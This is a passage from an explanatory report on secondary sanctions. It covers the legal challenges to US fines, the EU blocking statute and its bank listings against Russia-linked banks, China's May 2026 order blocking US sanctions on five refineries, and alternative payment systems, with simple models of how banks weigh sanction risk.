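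Fines and prosecutions are harder to defend because they punish a foreign company instead of withdrawing a privilege. American courts have nonetheless accepted a thin connection to the United States. In 2016 federal agents in Florida arrested Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian gold trader who had arranged dollar payments for Iran between foreign companies and foreign banks. Zarrab argued that prosecutors had "manufactured" a case from the incidental role of American banks, but the judge held that clearing the payments was an export of services from the United States. Ruys and Ryngaert consider that link too weak and have similar doubts about penalties that depend only on a product's American origin.

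If they are right, a fine is legally more doubtful than the loss of dollar accounts, even though a bank might survive a large fine more easily. Washington can also withdraw a bank's dollar accounts over a payment in yuan, which involves no dollar clearing on which to base a fine.

Critics reply that the distinction ignores the penalty's purpose, which is to make the Turkish bank refuse customers whom Turkish law allows it to serve. The Treasury has no objection to the bank's business in New York. By refusing those customers, the bank would impose in Turkey a policy that the Turkish parliament has not adopted. On this view, secondary sanctions violate the principle of non-intervention, which forbids states from coercing one another over matters that each may decide freely. A country's trade with its neighbours is normally one of those matters.

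The International Court of Justice applied the principle of non-intervention in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. It found that American support for armed rebels was unlawful intervention, but did not find that the American trade embargo was. The embargo restricted only America's own trade, so the judgment does not settle whether a country may use its market to control trade between two others. The UN General Assembly has repeatedly condemned unilateral sanctions, but Ruys and Ryngaert cite research that finds these resolutions insufficient to create a binding rule. They also consider the non-intervention principle too vague to give a clear answer.

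The coercion argument is strongest when the punished conduct has nothing to do with the privilege the state withdraws. The United States has an obvious reason to keep payments for Russian missiles out of New York, but the yuan payment never passed through New York. Existing practice still favours the United States, because states also deny ships entry to their ports for what they did on the high seas. In some cases, a better objection may be that the penalty is arbitrary or disproportionate, since a bank could lose all its dollar business over a payment it had no reliable way to recognise as dangerous.

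The bank would have trouble finding a court to hear any of this. Private parties cannot enforce WTO agreements in American courts, and those courts apply a clear act of Congress even when it conflicts with customary international law. If the Treasury froze the bank's property as well as closing its accounts, the bank might be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty. The United States has such a treaty with Turkey but not with Malaysia.

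## How have China and the European Union responded?

China and the European Union have both forbidden companies to obey certain American sanctions, but there is little sign that these laws have changed what banks do. In May 2026 China ordered its companies to ignore US sanctions on five oil refineries, but within days its bank regulator reportedly told the largest banks to stop making new loans to the refineries. The EU has also adopted a milder version of America's secondary sanctions. Since July 2025 it has barred European companies from dealing with 22 banks and branches outside Russia, though it later lifted the ban on six of them.

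### The European blocking statute

The EU adopted its blocking statute in November 1996 to counter American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It applies only to the foreign laws named in its annex. Hilgenstock describes four main provisions:

- EU companies and residents may not comply with those laws.
- EU courts may not recognise or enforce foreign judgments based on them.
- Anyone who suffers a loss because of them can claim compensation in an EU court.
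- Companies must tell the European Commission if the laws affect their interests.

A company that would suffer serious damage can ask the Commission for permission to comply. In 2018 the EU updated the annex to cover the Iran sanctions that President Trump was restoring.

The leading case began that November. Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank that the United States had just put back on its sanctions list. It gave no reason. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. Bank Melli sued, and a Hamburg court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the statute. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, decided in December 2021, the court gave three main answers:

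1. The ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything.
2. A company can normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying the American sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason.
3. A court can annul a termination that broke the ban, unless this would harm the company out of proportion to the statute's aims. It should also consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission.

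The second answer makes silence a weaker defence. The third helps companies with a lot of American business, which are also the ones American threats influence most, because the more a company could lose in the United States, the better its argument that keeping the Iranian customer would be disproportionate.

The penalties are also unequal. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the EU's blocking statute is €500,000, while BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in the United States for breaking primary sanctions. A European bank that had to break either EU or US law would choose the European fine. Most companies left Iran despite the statute, and the INSTEX trading scheme did not bring them back.

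European companies also obey American sanctions that the statute doesn't cover. In December 2019 the United States threatened to sanction companies laying pipe for Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Allseas, the Swiss-based company laying it, left the project "effectively overnight", according to Hilgenstock. The statute's annex doesn't cover Executive Order 14114 either, so a bank in Frankfurt can refuse a payment for Russian microcontrollers for fear of the US Treasury without breaking the statute.

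### The EU's own list of banks

The EU considers secondary sanctions a violation of international law and has called at the United Nations for their elimination. It has nonetheless given itself a similar power. Article 5ad of Regulation 833/2014, its main law on trade with Russia, bars EU companies from any direct or indirect transaction with the foreign banks and crypto firms that EU governments list.

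In June 2024, the EU gave itself the power to list banks that help Russia obtain goods such as the common high priority (CHP) items. Its 18th package of sanctions against Russia, in July 2025, widened the grounds to include significantly frustrating the purpose of EU sanctions or supporting Russia's war. Processing payments or financing exports can be enough for a listing. A separate provision, Article 5ac, covers banks that connect to SPFS, the Russian central bank's messaging network.

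The EU has used the two articles against these banks:

- **July 2025, 18th package.** Heihe Rural Commercial Bank and Heilongjiang Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank, in China. The EU accused them of providing crypto services to Russia, according to WorldECR's *China sanctions Lithuanian banks in retaliation for 18th Sanctions Package measures* (2025).
- **October 2025, 19th package.** Tolubay and Eurasian Savings Bank in Kyrgyzstan; Dushanbe City Bank, Spitamen and Commerzbank of Tajikistan; VTB's Kazakh subsidiary; and BelVEB, Belgazprombank, Alfa-Bank, Sberbank and VTB in Belarus. These names come from TASS's *EU bans transactions with several CIS banks under 19th sanctions package*. TASS's *EU imposing ban on transactions with MTS Bank, Alfa-Bank from November 12* (2025) adds VTB's Shanghai branch. Fergana's *EU’s 19th Sanctions Package Includes Banks from Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan* gives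 three reasons for listing: Russian ownership, close links to Russia's financial system, and large cross-border payments that strengthen its economy.
- **April 2026, 20th package.** Keremet Bank and Capital Bank of Central Asia in Kyrgyzstan, Joint Development Bank in Laos and Yelo Bank in Azerbaijan. Ashurst's *Overview of the EU's 20th sanctions package* says the reason was their connection to SPFS or an equivalent network.
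- **July 2026, 21st package.** Chinggis Khaan Bank in Mongolia and the Indian operations of Sberbank and VTB, all named in Noerr's *21st sanctions package* (2026). The EU listed them for frustrating its sanctions, and a fifth Kyrgyz bank for its connection to SPFS, according to Steptoe.

On 23 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a 22nd package of sanctions on Russia. It would cut another 60 Russian banks off SWIFT and target payment networks in third countries (Kenyon, 2026, *More Russia Sanctions Coming*). EU governments had not adopted the package by the next day.

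Nine of the 22 banks and branches are in Belarus or belong to Russian banks. The EU has since lifted its ban on six of the other 13. In April 2026 it removed the two Chinese and three Tajik banks from its list after they promised to stop the activities it had listed them for. In July it removed an Azerbaijani bank, apparently Yelo, saying the problem had been dealt with. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia* calls such removals a "sign of success".

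They suggest that small banks value access to Europe enough to make promises. No public payment records show whether the banks kept those promises or whether their Russian customers moved to other banks.

CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox*, a Chinese commentary, offers a different explanation for the removal of the two Chinese banks, presenting it as a successful use of countermeasures. A few days after the EU's ban on the banks took effect in August 2025, China forbade its companies to deal with two small Lithuanian banks, Urbo Bankas and Mano Bankas. It lifted that ban on 24 April 2026, one day after the EU removed the Chinese banks (Xinhua, *China lifts countermeasures against two EU financial institutions*, 2026).

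China's retaliation may have helped get its banks removed from the EU's sanctions list, but the EU removed the Tajik banks on the same day for the same stated reason, and there is no sign that Tajikistan had retaliated. The Chinese ban also put little pressure on the two Lithuanian banks it targeted. Neither operated in China, and Urbo Bankas (2026) said the measures had no material impact on its business.

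### Why a European listing frightens banks less

The European and American penalties both forbid the sanctioning side's own companies to deal with the foreign bank, and neither requires that bank to obey. They differ mainly in their effect on other foreign banks. A Chinese bank that deals with a Kyrgyz bank blocked by the United States risks American sanctions itself. If the Kyrgyz bank is only on the European list, the Chinese bank faces no such automatic risk and has less reason to cut it off.

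The EU also acts more slowly because all 27 governments have to agree to a listing, whereas the US Treasury can act alone. The Treasury blocked Keremet 15 months before the EU listed it.

Losing access to Europe usually harms a bank less than losing access to dollars. In April 2025 the dollar was on one side of about 89% of currency trades and the euro of about 29%, according to the Bank for International Settlements. (The shares of all currencies add up to 200% because every trade involves two.) Banks in Asia often use dollars even when neither customer is American, but have less reason to use euros for trade that doesn't involve Europe.

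A hypothetical small bank that earns $2 million from Russian payments should refuse them if it thinks the chance of a $50 million American penalty is above 4%. If it faced a $5 million European penalty instead, the chance would have to be above 40%. A large Chinese bank with branches in Luxembourg and customers who export to Germany would lose far more from an EU listing, but the EU has not listed such a bank.

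Oil tankers provide some evidence on the difference. By late October 2025 the EU had listed 526 tankers linked to Russian oil and the United States 215, but Hilgenstock reports that the American listings had the stronger effect. Anyone who insured, unloaded or bought from an American-listed ship risked sanctions too. Banks may not respond exactly as shipowners do, but they also fear secondary sanctions.

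European measures can still have quick effects outside Europe. Soon after the EU published its July 2026 package, which covered nearly 100 Russian banks, the money-transfer service Zolotaya Korona stopped transfers from Russia to Georgia, Kazakhstan, Belarus and Azerbaijan, according to Meduza (2026). Many of its users were Russians who had moved abroad, so the stoppage is weak evidence about payments for chips.

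The EU also uses export bans, which can stop a sale even if banks are willing to handle the payment. In April 2026 it banned exports of certain metalworking machines and telecoms equipment to Kyrgyzstan. This was the first time it had used its power to restrict trade with a whole country because of sanctions evasion.

### China's order of May 2026

China's blocking rules, issued in January 2021, allow the Commerce Ministry to forbid compliance with foreign measures that it considers an unjustified use of power outside the foreign country's territory. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed that June, lets the government freeze the assets of foreigners who take part in sanctions against China and ban dealings with them. It also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out such sanctions. China used this law against the Lithuanian banks.

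The ministry did not issue an order under the blocking rules for more than five years. According to Bloomberg's *China's Rare Defiance Of US Sanctions Sparks Showdown Over Banks* (2026), China had often condemned American sanctions while quietly letting its companies comply. That changed after the United States sanctioned Hengli, one of China's largest private refiners, in April 2026 over Iranian oil. OFAC also warned foreign banks about the risk of dealing with independent Chinese refineries.

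On 2 May China's Commerce Ministry prohibited recognising, enforcing or complying with US sanctions on five companies: Hengli's Dalian refinery, Shandong Shouguang Luqing, Shandong Jincheng, Hebei Xinhai and Shandong Shengxing (China Daily, *China blocks US sanctions on five Chinese firms*, 2026). The order binds Chinese companies and citizens, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreigners in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). The ministry can fine those who disobey, and a refinery can sue a bank that stops serving it because of the sanctions.

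The banks asked their regulator for guidance. Four days after the order, Bloomberg reported that the regulator had advised the largest banks to suspend new loans to the five refineries and review their existing business with them. The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners* (2026) adds that the advice was verbal and that the banks were to pause new yuan loans but not call in existing ones. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

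If the report is right, one part of the Chinese government publicly banned compliance with the US sanctions while another privately encouraged limited compliance. The two instructions don't directly contradict each other, because a bank can keep a refinery's account open and still refuse it a new loan, and the regulator described the pause as temporary. But for a refinery that needs credit to buy its next cargo of crude, the result could be much the same as if the bank had fully complied.

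### Caught between two laws

The US Treasury could cut off a large Chinese bank's dollar accounts if the bank keeps processing payments for one of the five refineries. But if the bank stops, the refinery could sue it and the Commerce Ministry could fine it. Squire Patton Boggs suggests seeking an exemption from the ministry or a licence from OFAC. According to Fortune (2026), the ministry may grant an exemption for exceptional hardship, and banks can also use yuan to make their transactions less visible to American authorities.

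The Chinese order adds a cost to refusing. Let D be the expected cost of lawsuits and fines. With G for the bank's gain from the business, L for its loss if sanctioned and p for the probability of sanctions, it now refuses when

p × L > G + D.

For a large bank with $2 million to gain and $1.5 billion to lose, the threshold without the order is 0.13%. If refusing the customer carries a 20% chance of having to pay $50 million, D is $10 million and the threshold rises to 12 ÷ 1,500, or 0.8%. The order changes the bank's decision from refusing to keeping the customer only if the bank puts the probability of sanctions between those two figures.

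The order might also make Washington more cautious about sanctioning Chinese banks. Analysts at Eurasia Group told Bloomberg that Beijing would probably respond more forcefully if the United States sanctioned the refineries' banks. The Trump administration spared China's major banks in its August sanctions over Iran, but earlier administrations had spared them too, so the order may have made no difference.

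So far, these laws have probably affected how companies explain a refusal more than whether they refuse. Telekom gave Bank Melli no reason, and the Chinese regulator reportedly gave its advice verbally. A Chinese bank that drops a refinery now has good reason to cite credit risk or missing documents rather than OFAC, which makes the effect of American sanctions harder to measure. A few lawsuits by the refineries could make banks less willing to drop them if Chinese courts awarded large damages.

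The order doesn't cover the electronics trade with Russia. A Shanghai bank that rejects a Russian importer's payment for microcontrollers violates no known Chinese blocking order. A Chinese distributor under American sanctions might be able to sue a bank that closed its account. The Russian buyer is in a weaker position because the law protects Chinese companies. American threats to banks over AI chips for Alibaba or ByteDance would be a much more obvious target for a new order.

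### Payment systems outside the dollar

China and Russia have also tried to reduce their dependence on American and European payment systems. The largest alternative is CIPS, which settles cross-border payments in yuan. By its own figures, it processed about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024.

Chinese banks had access to CIPS, China's yuan payment system, throughout 2024 and still refused Russian payments. CIPS does not protect the dollar accounts they use for other customers.

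Joining SPFS can increase a bank's risk of sanctions. The EU banned its own banks outside Russia from using the network in June 2024 and has since listed foreign banks for connecting to it. OFAC warned in November 2024 that it would treat joining as a red flag.

Digital currencies issued by central banks could remove correspondent banks from cross-border payments. In mBridge, a project of the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, commercial banks pay each other directly on a shared ledger. Russia is not a member. By November 2025, mBridge had processed payments worth about 387 billion yuan ($55 billion) in total, according to China's central bank. That is roughly half of what CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, handled on an average working day in 2024.

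Russia's largest banks were due to start offering the country's own digital rouble on 1 September 2026. The EU had already banned its companies from using it in May. A chip dealer in Hong Kong who was paid in digital roubles would still have to exchange them for something more useful, as with A7's rouble token.

These systems would weaken the American threat more if they gradually reduced the amount of dollar business that banks could lose. That could take a long time, since the yuan was on one side of only about 8.5% of currency trades in April 2025. Even if the large bank stood to lose $500 million instead of $1.5 billion, it would still refuse $2 million of Russian business if the probability of sanctions were above 0.4%.
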